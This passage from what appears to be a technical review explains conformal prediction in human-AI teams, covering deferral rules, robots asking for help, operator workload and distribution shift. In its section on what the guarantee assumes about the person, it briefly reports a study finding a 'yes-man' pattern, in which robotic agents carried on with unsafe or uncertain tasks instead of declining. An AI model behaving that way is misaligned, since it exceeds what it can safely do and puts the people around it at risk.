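- In ImageNet-16H, the sets came from real people's labels, but they represent a group's votes and not one person's doubts.
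- In a medical task with synthetic patient records, a rule-based diagnostic system supplied the "human" sets. Its top-two sets covered 87% of diagnoses at an average size of 1.95. Combining them with GPT-5 gave 93% at 1.65. Combining them with the weaker GPT-4o also gave 93%, but at 3.14.
- In a task that predicted crime rates, the "human" intervals were the true values plus random noise.

The crime task probably overstates how well the method works, because random noise is unrelated to the model's mistakes, whereas a real expert may make mistakes on the same communities as the model. All three experiments also measured only the sets, not the final choice a person still has to make from a set, such as between the dog and the child.

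### Choosing among several experts

A system can select different experts for each case instead of pooling everyone's votes, as Paat and Shen (2025) do in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*. Their method needs a confusion matrix for each expert, which records how often the expert gives each label when a particular label is true.

The conformal set changes how much an expert's answer counts. Suppose that when the shape is a dog, one operator says "dog" 45% of the time, "bag" 25%, "box" 20% and "child" 10%. If the model's set is {dog, child}, the method ignores the other labels and rescales the operator's rate for "dog" to 0.45/0.55, or 82%.

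1. Discard experts whose first answer is outside the model's set.
2. For each label in the set, convert the remaining experts' rescaled rates to odds and multiply them. The label with the largest product becomes the provisional answer.
3. Keep the experts whose rescaled rate for the provisional answer is above 50%.
4. Let them choose from the set, and combine their choices, usually by majority vote.

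The operator above would fail the 50% test with all four labels but passes it with two. Paat and Shen report that, in simulations using people's recorded labels for two image collections, this selection beat both random groups of experts and groups chosen to favour the majority's answer.

The method assumes that experts err independently, which is as doubtful for operators who trained together as for language-model agents. Most of the selected experts will already have given the provisional answer, so their agreement in the final vote is weak confirmation of it. If the model's set omits the correct answer, no selection of experts can recover it, because they must all choose from that set.

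### When people learn the model's habits

Calibrated thresholds are based on how people behaved during calibration, and that behaviour may change as they use the software. An operator who notices that the software usually adds missing answers may stop listing second choices. Another may list more options because the software removes the implausible ones. Noorani and colleagues call this human-to-AI adaptation.

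In the example of the operator whose sets contained the true label in 800 of 1,000 cases, the software kept 760 of those labels and recovered 140 of the 200 that the operator missed. Now the operator starts listing a third option, which adds the true label in 100 of the 200 cases missed before. The images and the model's probabilities stay the same. The model often gives the true label a low probability in these 100 difficult cases, so the software might keep only 85 of those labels. It might recover 60 of the 100 that the operator still misses, which are harder still.

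| | Two options | Three options | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels removed from the operator's sets | 40 of 800 (5.0%) | 55 of 900 (6.1%) | 5% |
| Missed labels not recovered | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 30% |
| Overall coverage | 90.0% | 90.5% | – |

The operator's sets have improved, but both limits fail because moving cases between the groups changed the scores in each group. An engineer who monitored only overall coverage would see a slight improvement.

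The online version of the method adjusts the thresholds after each case, once someone has established the true label. If the operator's set contained the truth, only b changes:

b ← b + η(m − ε)

where m is 1 if the software removed the true label and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. If the operator missed the truth, the software updates a in the same way with δ. With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, each wrong removal raises b by 0.0095 and each correct decision lowers it by 0.0005, so the changes cancel out when one decision in twenty is wrong. The rule doesn't need to know why the error rate changed.

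Its long-run guarantee requires no assumption about how people behave, but it can remain weak for a long time. With this step size and 1,000 cases in which the operator had the true answer, it ensures only that the average error is within about 10 percentage points of the target. A step ten times as large reduces this to 1.1 points, but one mistake then moves the threshold by 0.095, which can noticeably change the next set. In Noorani and colleagues' experiment, the online version stayed close to its targets while fixed thresholds drifted. However, the experiment simulated people's adaptation with a scripted switch from top-two to top-three sets and did not use the behaviour of people who had worked with the model.

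### Several rounds with real participants

In the method above, the software edits the set last, so its edits can't affect the proposal in the same case. *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) instead studies conversations in which the person and the model take turns offering a set and a message, so the model's first set can change the person's second. As with the robot's safety margin, data collected under one threshold may not describe how people behave under another, so this paper's method uses only online updates.

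Users also have to decide what counts as harm. It could mean that the model's set drops a true answer that is in the person's current set, that the person has proposed twice in a row, or that the person has ever mentioned. The limits currently apply to errors as a share of all problems, so if people have the true answer in half of the problems, a 5% limit on harm allows the software to drop it in 10% of those.

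The researchers first simulated the exchanges with two language models, one playing the clinician. They then recruited 50 people online, who each completed 20 trials. Participants saw a cluttered image for one second and gave a range of three consecutive numbers for how many shapes of one kind, such as triangles, it contained. An assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Flash was given a noisy version of the image and responded with its own set of numbers. Participants looked at the image again for half a second and revised their range. The assistant then updated its set, and participants gave a final answer.

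Noorani and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of three settings. Setting A had a 5% limit on harm and a 50% limit on how often the assistant failed to supply an answer the person had missed. Setting B raised the harm limit to 30%, and setting C raised the limit on missed answers to 70%. People abandoned correct answers more often in B than in A, and recovered missed answers more often in A than in C. Because the assignment was random, this is fairly direct evidence that the limits on the model's sets affect people's decisions.

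The differences within each setting were larger. In setting A, people who had the right answer abandoned it in 35.3% of trials where the assistant left it out, compared with 5.1% of other trials. The 35.3% figure is imprecise because a 5% limit over about 330 trials allows only about 17 such omissions. The assistant may also have failed on harder images, where people would have wavered anyway.

In setting B, people who had missed the answer included it in their final range in only 35.8% of the trials where the assistant's set contained it, and in 6.4% of the trials where it didn't. The coverage of a combined set can therefore greatly overstate how often a person who uses it ends up with the right answer.

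## Deciding when to ask a person

Asking a person for help doesn't guarantee a good decision, because people often fail to use the right answer even when a model shows it to them. Asking also takes up the person's time, and the robot or agent may have to wait for the reply. Engineers therefore need a rule for which cases are worth asking about.

### The cost rule

Suppose the booking agent has a probability p of choosing the wrong ward, and a wrong delivery costs C minutes of staff time. A receptionist would choose the wrong ward with probability h, and asking her costs a minutes. The agent should ask when

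pC > a + hC, or equivalently p > h + a/C

The left-hand side of the first inequality is the expected loss from the agent's error. The right-hand side is the loss from asking plus the expected loss from the receptionist's error. If a wrong delivery wastes 40 minutes, a question takes 2 minutes and the receptionist is wrong 5% of the time, the agent should ask whenever p is above 10%. If a wrong delivery wastes only 4 minutes, the agent should ask only when p is above 55%. An agent that is 80% sure (p = 20%) should therefore ask in the first case but not in the second.

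A simpler rule doesn't account for the person who would take the case. In 1970, Chow studied a classifier that can either answer or decline, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and a fixed penalty λ for declining. Lin and colleagues explain that the best policy is to decline whenever the probability of the most likely answer is below 1 − λ. This confidence threshold works if the model's probabilities are accurate and the penalty for declining is always the same. When a person takes the declined cases, the penalty varies because people are better at some cases than at others.

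### Learning where the person is better

Suppose half of the agent's difficult cases involve faded labels and half involve storage codes. The agent reads 85% of the labels and 70% of the codes correctly. The receptionist reads 98% of the labels but only 60% of the codes, which she rarely sees. The table compares four rules, assuming that the agent's confidence matches its accuracy.

| Rule | Labels read correctly | Codes read correctly | Overall |
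|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 85% | 70% | 77.5% |
| Ask when confidence is below 80% | 85% | 60% | 72.5% |
| Always ask | 98% | 60% | 79% |
| Ask only about labels | 98% | 70% | 84% |

The 80% threshold does worse than never asking, because it sends the receptionist the cases where she is less accurate than the agent. Better calibration would not help, since the agent's confidence already matches its accuracy. No threshold can produce the last row, because the agent is more confident about labels than about codes.

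Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates where the person is better. Let r(x) be 1 if the system asks about case x and 0 if it answers by itself. Training minimises the average of

(1 − r(x)) × (model's loss) + r(x) × (person's loss + cost of asking)

The system learns its predictions and the rule r together. If its estimates are accurate, it follows the cost rule and asks a person only when the model's expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the cost of asking.

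The yes-or-no choice in r makes this average hard to minimise directly, so engineers replace it with a smoother function. According to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), as reported by Lin and colleagues, common replacements based on confidence can miss the best combination of model and rule even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag instead treat "ask" as one more label the model can predict.

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that in most of this research there is one model and one person, and the rule is learned in advance from labelled data and recorded expert decisions. To learn a rule this way, the hospital would need the receptionist's answers to many cases that the agent normally handles alone.

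Learning during use avoids this but leaves the records incomplete. *To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that passes some questions to experts. The system gets feedback on the model's answer only when an expert reviews it. If the model is right 70% of the time when it reports high confidence, there is a 17% chance that its first five reviewed high-confidence answers are all correct. A system that relied only on this record would estimate 100% accuracy and stop asking experts about such answers, so it would never get the reviews that could correct its estimate.

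Saketos and colleagues therefore use a cautious lower bound on accuracy. For a system that expects 1,000 questions, their formula gives a bound of 17% after five correct answers out of five, and 84% after fifty out of fifty. The system keeps asking until it has enough evidence to stop. Their analysis assumes that experts are always right, so it would have to be extended to handle the receptionist's trouble with storage codes.

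### How KnowNo decides to ask

A robot that follows spoken instructions may have to choose between several plans. For example, someone might tell it to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to decide when the robot should ask for help.

1. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
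2. The model chooses among the five letters, and its probability for each letter becomes that option's score.
3. The software keeps every option whose score is above a cut-off. Engineers set the cut-off beforehand from scenarios with known correct answers, by the usual conformal rule.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

If the cut-off is 0.2 and the scores are 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, the robot asks. Scoring single letters avoids the problem that longer descriptions of a plan tend to get lower probabilities.

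The researchers used 400 calibration scenarios and wanted 99% confidence that their particular calibration set would meet the coverage target. A target of 85% then requires aiming for average coverage of about 89%.

Plans with several steps need more care because the robot's earlier actions change what it sees later. If each of five steps had a separate 95% guarantee, the guaranteed coverage for the whole plan would be only 75%. Ren and colleagues instead treat each complete sequence as one case and score it by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct step. The resulting cut-off applies at every step, and the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

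The researchers tested two real robots with PaLM 2-L, a Google language model of the time. One robot sorted toy food on a table according to a simulated person's preferences, with a target of 75% and 50 trials per method that asked for help. The other handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options from most to least confident until their probabilities reach a chosen total. The researchers tuned it to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation.

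| Task and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo asked fewer questions for the same planning success, but it still asked for help in two-thirds of the kitchen trials and nearly all of the sorting trials. Newer language models would probably need less help. The method also works with a poor model if it can ask more questions. When GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, planned the kitchen tasks, the plans still met the target but the help rate rose to 86%.

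In the kitchen, 87% of the robot's plans were correct, but it completed only 76% of tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of plan, and assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly and that the robot can carry out the plan it chooses.

### What the guarantee assumes about the person

KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the person always picks the correct option if it is in the set, and stops the robot if it isn't. Suppose the robot asks for help in 67% of cases, and the sets contain the correct option 85% of the time, both when the robot asks and when it doesn't. If the person picks the correct option from only 90% of the sets that contain it, overall success falls to about 79%.

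This assumption is reasonable when the person who gave the instruction also answers the question, because they know which bowl they meant. A remote operator may have to guess, because even a valid set of options doesn't determine which one to pick. In a longer task, a wrong answer early on also leads to situations outside the calibration data, because those data contain only sequences in which the earlier steps were correct.

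When the wrong option is the only one left in the set, the robot carries it out without asking, so a person can't stop it. Under the guarantee, this is the same kind of failure as a halted task. KnowNo uses one failure rate for everything, so it would ask just as readily about two equally safe places to put a sponge as about the two bowls. A later extension in the same paper handles several acceptable options but doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be.

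Lin and colleagues describe several works from 2026 that address parts of this problem. Kotte builds prediction sets that jointly cover all the stages of a software pipeline, which could in principle include the camera software as well as the planner. Yeke and colleagues tested whether robotic agents decline unsafe or uncertain tasks, and found a "yes-man" pattern in which the agents proceeded even when they were uncertain about what they saw or could physically do. One part of a system may therefore produce a useful uncertainty estimate that the rest of the system doesn't act on.

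Deng and colleagues' agent picks the question expected to most reduce its uncertainty about the user's intention, and asks it only if the gain is worth the interruption. Suppose a parcel is for a surgeon with probability 1/2, and for a nurse or a pharmacist with probability 1/4 each. "Is it for the surgeon?" gives one bit of information on average, while "Is it for the nurse?" gives only 0.81 bits. "Who is it for?" gives 1.5 bits if the user knows the answer.

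### When the same risk calls for different actions

The cost rule compares two complete courses of action, so the probability of failure is only part of it. Intervention advantage makes the comparison explicit:

A = E(utility if someone intervenes now) − E(utility if the agent continues)

where E is the expected value given everything that has happened so far. An intervention is worthwhile if A is positive after subtracting its cost.

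Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of having chosen the wrong ward. Asking a person takes 2 minutes, and the person always knows the answer. The table shows the expected time lost, in minutes, at three moments.

| Situation | Cost of continuing | Cost of asking | Advantage of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The booking is a draft, and a mistake takes 5 minutes to correct | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| The robot is about to leave a blood sample that would spoil, at a cost of 100 minutes | 20 | 2 | 18 |
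| The robot has left the sample, and nobody can save it if the ward is wrong | 20 | 22 | −2 |

The risk of failure is 20% in every row, but asking is worthwhile only just before the irreversible step. A system that asks whenever the risk is above 15% would waste a question in both the first and third rows. Waiting can provide more evidence about whether help is needed, but it may then be too late to use that help. Engineers can also restrict irreversible operations in advance, for example by always requiring approval before a robot releases a blood sample. This rule doesn't need a precise estimate for each case, but it makes the agent ask unnecessarily when it is right.

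Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured this difference in ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks. They replayed an agent's run up to a chosen point, then separately tried continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting, whereas ordinary logs show the result of only one action. They trained controllers on the results and measured regret, which is how far the chosen action's utility falls short of the best action's.

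Among points where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. These two groups were mixed along the risk scale, so no threshold could separate them. Recalibration could not separate them either, because it changes the scores but not their order, so thresholds can only divide the points in the same ways as before. It reduced one confidence score's calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left its regret at 0.318.

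Average regret fell from 0.513 to 0.094 when the researchers trained the score to predict the utility of handing over instead of the risk of failure, while keeping the inputs and learning method the same. They then tested controllers on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the stronger helper. A controller that had learned from the results of interventions handed over in 35% of tasks and succeeded in 45%, while one that responded to predicted failure handed over in 48% and succeeded in 37%. Handing over every task gave a success rate of 40%.

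This is strong evidence that a risk score can be a poor guide to intervention, but the size of the gain depends on the task. It was small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only intervention was having the same model check its answer. The cases where a person helps may also differ from those where GPT-5.4 does, and engineers can't replay events on a real pavement or with a real patient to see what would have happened otherwise.

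Interrupting an agent can do harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that corrections from another language model consistently worsened the performance of agents that usually succeeded. Agents that often failed gained only about one to three percentage points. To see why, suppose an intervention rescues 20% of failing runs and spoils 10% of successful ones. An agent that succeeds half the time gains 5 points, while one that succeeds 90% of the time loses 7. The paper recommends measuring both rates in a small pilot before deployment. Interventions by human operators need the same test, especially if the operators take over without knowing what the robot was doing.

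### When everyone asks at once

A question also takes longer to answer when many others are waiting. Suppose 100 delivery robots each make one request an hour. Eight operators can each clear 20 requests an hour, or 160 together, so they keep up. Now suppose a power cut like the one in San Francisco in 2025 affects many streets at once and triples each robot's requests. The operators then receive 300 requests an hour and can clear only 160, so the backlog grows by 140 an hour.

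After one hour, a new request has to wait about 53 minutes. If demand then returns to normal, the operators can clear only 60 backlogged requests an hour, so the backlog lasts another 2 hours and 20 minutes. One such hour a week would raise the average to just 101 requests an hour, so a limit on the long-run average workload would not reveal the problem. The hospital would need 15 operators to keep up during the event.

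This calculation assumes that robots can carry on with other work and make more requests while earlier ones are unanswered. If each robot has to stop until someone answers, the backlog levels off when about 53 robots are moving and the other 47 are waiting on the pavement, because the moving robots make roughly 160 requests an hour.

Each request also delays the ones behind it. Operators clear 160 requests an hour, so one extra request at the start of the event delays every later request by 22.5 seconds until the backlog is gone. This affects about 533 requests and adds 200 minutes of waiting in total, although the extra request takes an operator only three minutes.

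Suppose a mistake is as bad as losing 400 minutes, operators make mistakes 2% of the time and a question normally takes 4 minutes. The robot should then ask when its risk of error is above 3%. At the start of the event, the total time lost to a question is 204 minutes, which raises the threshold to 53%. But a robot should not cross a road with a 40% risk of error just because the operators are busy. Engineers should include another option in the comparison, such as waiting in a safe place or taking a longer route.

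Saketos and colleagues derive a rule of this kind, in which the system asks a person when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the cost of review plus the expected increase in future waiting costs. The confidence the model needs to act without asking therefore falls as the queue grows. In tests on medical exam questions, allowing for the queue made no difference when experts answered each question before the next one arrived, but it made a large difference when they were slower. The analysis assumes that the pattern of arrivals stays the same over time, and a power cut would break that assumption. The robots would need a separate way to detect that many of them had started asking for the same reason.

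### Fatigue, over-reliance and delay

An operator's error rate can also change during a shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites research on how people's vigilance declines during long tasks. It also cites a report by Berlin and colleagues of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when a typical workload was 50. One case can't show how quickly accuracy falls, but it illustrates why it is doubtful to assume a fixed error rate.

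The method bases each decision partly on how many cases the person has already handled. In one example fatigue curve, the person's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to nearly 100% as they warm up, then falls towards 70%. The system learns to save the person for cases where they will help most, within upper and lower limits on their workload. It was more accurate than existing methods on four image collections when people handled the same share of cases. However, the fatigue was simulated, with no recovery during a session, and the simulated person's mistakes were random. Real people may tire at different rates and make more mistakes on the hardest images.

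Operators who rely too much on the robot make errors that resemble the robot's. In one setting of Noorani and colleagues' shape-counting experiment, when people had the correct answer but the assistant left it out, they abandoned it about a third of the time. The hospital could measure this effect by sending operators test requests whose suggested answer is known to be wrong.

Let p be the robot's error rate in the cases it asks about, h the operator's error rate when they check properly, and s the share of requests they approve without checking. The error rate after an answer is then

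sp + (1 − s)h

If the robot is wrong in 30% of these cases, and the operator approves 40% of them without checking and is wrong in 2% of the rest, the error rate after asking is 13.2%. An engineer who used the operator's 2% in the cost rule would greatly overestimate the value of asking.

The answer may also come too late. A robot that travels at 1.5 metres a second and asks 12 metres before a crossing gives the operator eight seconds to read the message, look at the video and decide. A distracted operator will need longer. The table adds each problem to the example in turn, assuming that 30% of answers miss the deadline and that the robot follows its own plan when they do. In the last row, fatigue raises the operator's error rate from 2% to 10%.

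| What the estimate includes | Error rate after asking |
|---|---|
| Operator who always checks and answers in time | 2% |
| Approval without checking | 13.2% |
| Late answers as well | 18.2% |
| Fatigue as well | 21.6% |

Asking still helps, since the robot alone would be wrong 30% of the time. But if a mistake counts as 400 lost minutes, each question prevents about 34 minutes of expected loss instead of 112. If the robot waited before the crossing for the reply, late answers would delay it but cause no wrong decisions, and the last figure would fall to 18%.

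The calculation treats the three problems as independent. During the power cut, they would probably get worse together, because a longer queue means later answers, more cases per operator and more pressure to approve suggestions quickly. Figures from a quiet afternoon would make asking look much more useful than it is. Engineers can record the queue length, the operator's workload and the response time with every request, and estimate the operator's error rate separately for busy periods.

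## Keeping estimates valid when the environment changes

Besides lengthening the operators' queue, a power cut turns off street lights and crossing signals, so the delivery robot's camera images are darker and pedestrians cross when they would normally wait. This is an exogenous shift, because the robot did not cause it, and it can invalidate thresholds that engineers set on ordinary days. The engineers' options depend on which part of the data changed and how soon they learn the outcomes.

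### What can change

Let x be what the robot observes and y what the pedestrian does. Three things can change.

- The inputs, P(x). In winter, more encounters happen at dusk, but people at dusk behave as they always did at dusk. Researchers call this covariate shift or virtual drift.
- The relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y | x). The city shortens the green phase at a crossing whose signal the camera can't see, so people who look the same as before step out more often. This is concept shift or real drift.
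- The set of possible outcomes. A rental company puts scooters on the pavement, and some people get on one and ride off. The model's list contains only "wait", "step out" and "turn back".

Without outcome labels, engineers can detect a shift only if it affects the inputs, as *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) explains. Entropy and ensemble disagreement depend only on the inputs, so they can't reveal a pure concept shift, in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs doesn't. In the tests reported in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), such a shift left every label-free measure unchanged. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves that when models predict their own errors, no summary of those predictions detects a pure concept shift better than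 chance.

A change in how common each outcome is can be easier to detect. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) studies the case where the frequencies change but each outcome still looks the same. Suppose the robot's software flags 80% of the people who step out and 10% of those who wait. If 20% of people step out, it flags 24% of everyone. If the flagged share rises to 38%, then 40% must now be stepping out, and we can calculate this without labeling any encounters. The calculation fails if the people who step out have also started to look different.

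A change in how common each class is can break a conformal guarantee. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) resampled test images to change the class frequencies, and the prediction sets no longer reached their target coverage. The paper recommends reweighting the calibration data if the new frequencies are known, for example from patient records.

A prediction set can't contain an outcome that isn't on the model's list. If 4% of encounters end with a scooter ride, which isn't listed, even a set with all three listed outcomes covers at most 96% of encounters. The engineers may never notice unless the people who label the video can choose "other".

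### Testing for drift when outcomes arrive

Once outcomes arrive, engineers can test whether the new errors still resemble the calibration errors. For each new case they compute a p-value, which is roughly the share of errors at least as large as the new one. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe the test as a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the p-values won't spread evenly. One possible bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p after each case, so the money grows when p is below 0.5. If the data are exchangeable, the chance that the money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%. If ice makes the errors so large that every p-value is 0.1, the money grows by a factor of 1.4 per case and passes 100 units after 14 cases.

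This test can miss a large change. In *Conformal Blindness*, Szabadváry (2026) simulated two correlated variables with means of zero. When both means jumped to 2, the gambler's money grew beyond 10²⁵⁵. When they instead jumped to 20 and 10, the test detected nothing, because this jump left the relation between the variables intact. The prediction intervals also stayed valid and equally narrow. Engineers still need a separate test of the inputs to detect when the robot has entered unfamiliar streets.

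Prinster and colleagues combine the two. Their example is a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the patients become somewhat younger, the input test detects the change and the software starts to reweight the calibration data. The error test raises no alarm as long as the reweighted errors look normal. If the patients are much older than any in the data, reweighting fails and the error test raises an alarm. If a new microbe makes children unusually ill, the error test raises an alarm but the input test detects no change, which suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

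### How standard estimators perform

Early benchmarks of uncertainty under shift mostly damaged test images with noise or blur. Gillis and Trappenberg list the 2019 suites by Hendrycks and Dietterich and by Ovadia and colleagues as examples. Recent tests of this kind show that uncertainty can still help find errors after accuracy has collapsed. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), strong noise and blur reduced a model's overlap with the correct image regions from 0.764 to 0.186, while the AUROC of its uncertainty for finding wrong pixels fell only from 0.765 to 0.655. But most pixels were then wrong, so handing over the most uncertain ones could not make the result acceptable. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) reports that ensembles lost only some of their confidence on noisy inputs, and that networks with random parts switched off lost almost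 none. The paper used this comparison to show the advantages of its own method, so the finding needs independent confirmation.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) provides more realistic evidence. It tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with a coverage target of 95%. Under mild shift, the new cases came disproportionately from one end of the training range. Under severe shift, they lay beyond that range (for example, a hotter day than any in the training data), or came from engines with a new fault or from an air sensor's first winter. The table gives averages for five of the methods.

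| Method | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, mild shift | Coverage, severe shift | Interval width under severe shift (share of outcome range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (NGBoost) | 88% | 81% | 40% | 15% |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
| Reweighted conformal | 96% | 95% | 88% of the cases it answered | 36% |

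Under severe shift, none of the 11 methods that always gave an interval covered more than 75% of cases on average. The conformal Gaussian process, whose intervals grow with distance from the training data, did best, but its average interval spanned two-thirds of the outcome range. It covered every case in one dataset and 32% in another. The ensemble's intervals were wider where its errors were larger, but not wide enough. Choosing settings on the old data did not help either, since improvement on that data had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvement under severe shift.

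In the air sensor example, high coverage on held-out data gave little warning of a later drop. A Gaussian process trained on data from before December covered well over 90% of held-out hours from the same period, but its monthly coverage from December to March was between 69% and 74%.

### Reweighting the calibration data

Reweighting keeps the old calibration errors but gives more weight to situations that have become more common. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives the weight as

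w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Suppose 10 of 100 calibration encounters took place at dusk, but in winter half of all encounters do. Each dusk error then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each daytime error gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The new radius is the smallest one for which the errors within it make up 90% of the total weight. That total includes the weight of the new encounter, whose error is still unknown. If the new encounter is at dusk, its weight is 5 out of 105, or about 5%. This is less than the 10% allowed outside the radius, so a finite radius exists.

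With only two dusk encounters in the calibration set, each would have a weight of 25. The new case would then carry 25 out of 125, or 20%. This is more than the 10% of misses the engineers tolerate, so the radius is infinite and the method abstains. The effective sample size gives an earlier warning:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

It is 36 in the first example and 8 in the second, although both use 100 encounters.

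The method assumes that people at dusk behave as they did before, that the calibration data include every kind of situation the robot now meets, and that the weights are accurate. Engineers usually estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, which requires no outcome labels. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) instead chooses weights that minimise an upper bound on the loss of coverage. If behaviour drifts gradually, engineers can give recent errors more weight. If each error gets 1% less weight than the one after it, the effective sample size levels off at about 200.

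In Lawal and colleagues' tests, the reweighted method abstained on 85% of cases under severe shift. Under mild shift, it abstained on 76% of cases when the effective sample size was 7, and on at most 1% when that size was above 120. It abstained just as often with the exact weights, so better weight estimates would not have helped. The few answers it gave could also be wrong. For concrete older than any in the training data, it answered 3% of cases, and its predictions covered the true value in only 67% of those.

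A change in the relation produces no such warning, because the inputs still overlap and the weights look reasonable. The method still gives confident answers, and only labelled outcomes can show that those answers are wrong.

### Worst-case margins

Engineers can also choose a margin that holds for every shift up to a given size. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, describe a version by Aolaritei and colleagues with two allowances. Up to a share ρ of cases may change arbitrarily, and all other errors may grow by at most ε. With K calibration errors and a tolerated failure rate δ, the radius is

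r = (quantile of the errors at level 1 − β + ρ) + ε, where β = δ + (δ − ρ − 2)/K

For K = 1,000, δ = 0.10, ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0.2 metres, the radius is the 952nd smallest error plus 0.2 metres. Under the ordinary rule, it would be just the 901st smallest error. If 10% of cases could change arbitrarily, no finite radius would be enough.

This margin also covers changes in the relation, and it needs no labels as long as the shift stays within the limits, but someone has to choose those limits. They are too low if, once outcomes arrive, the robot has missed more often than the target rate, and too high to be useful if the robot can hardly move. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that every method for handling shift assumes some relation between the old setting and the new one. If engineers can't assume any, they need labels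 from the new setting.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the shift. After each outcome, they adjust the error rate used to build the sets, much as Noorani and colleagues' online method adjusts its thresholds:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target error rate, α_t is the working error rate in round t, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 if the set did not contain the outcome and 0 otherwise.

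With a target of 0.10 and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001. Suppose the pavement ices over and the robot's circle misses the pedestrian in ten of the next twenty rounds. The working rate changes from 0.10 to

0.10 + 10 × 0.001 − 10 × 0.009 = 0.02

With 999 calibration errors, the radius is now the 980th smallest error instead of the 900th. Three more misses in a row would push the working rate below zero. The set would then include every possible position, and the robot would have to stop.

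Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 when predicting stock market volatility and US election results by county. They ordered the counties by time zone to imitate election night. Fixed thresholds lost coverage whenever the time zone changed, while the adaptive sets kept coverage near 90%.

The method guarantees that after T rounds the share of misses differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

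where α₁ is the starting rate. In the robot's case this is 91/T, or 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 0.9 after 10,000. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the whole stream.

A good average miss rate can therefore include a dangerous period of frequent misses. Suppose the streets are quiet for 300 rounds and the robot never misses. The working rate climbs from 0.10 to 0.40, so the circles shrink. Then the pavement freezes, and the robot misses in 35 of the next 50 rounds, or 70% of them. Over all 350 rounds, it has missed exactly 10% of the time, and the working rate is back at 0.10.

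Engineers could cap the working rate at 0.10, so that a quiet period can't shrink the circles below their normal size. The robot could then miss at most 15 times in those 50 rounds before its sets became infinite, but its circles would be larger than necessary on quiet days. The engineers should also compute coverage over short periods. Gibbs and Candès averaged their stock market results over 500 trading days, and a month in which every set missed would lower such an average by only about four percentage points.

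### Planning with generated errors

Adaptive methods adjust only after mistakes. In February 2026, Rahaman and colleagues proposed a planning method designed to anticipate changes in the environment. It uses a measurable condition, such as traffic density or visibility, as a sign of how the environment has changed.

1. Engineers record prediction errors under several values of the condition.
2. They train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate prediction errors for any given value.
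3. In use, the vehicle measures the condition and generates 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples of errors.
4. It takes the largest scaled error in each sample and computes the conformal quantile of these maxima.
5. It adds a worst-case margin for the gap between generated and real errors, and plans a path that avoids the resulting regions.

Generating errors takes less computation than generating whole trajectories. If the margin is large enough and the planner always finds a feasible path, the vehicle avoids collisions throughout at least 90% of runs. To estimate the gap, engineers need some real runs under the same condition, or under similar conditions if that one is new. They can also calculate an upper bound on the gap from the diffusion model's training error, measured on held-out data.

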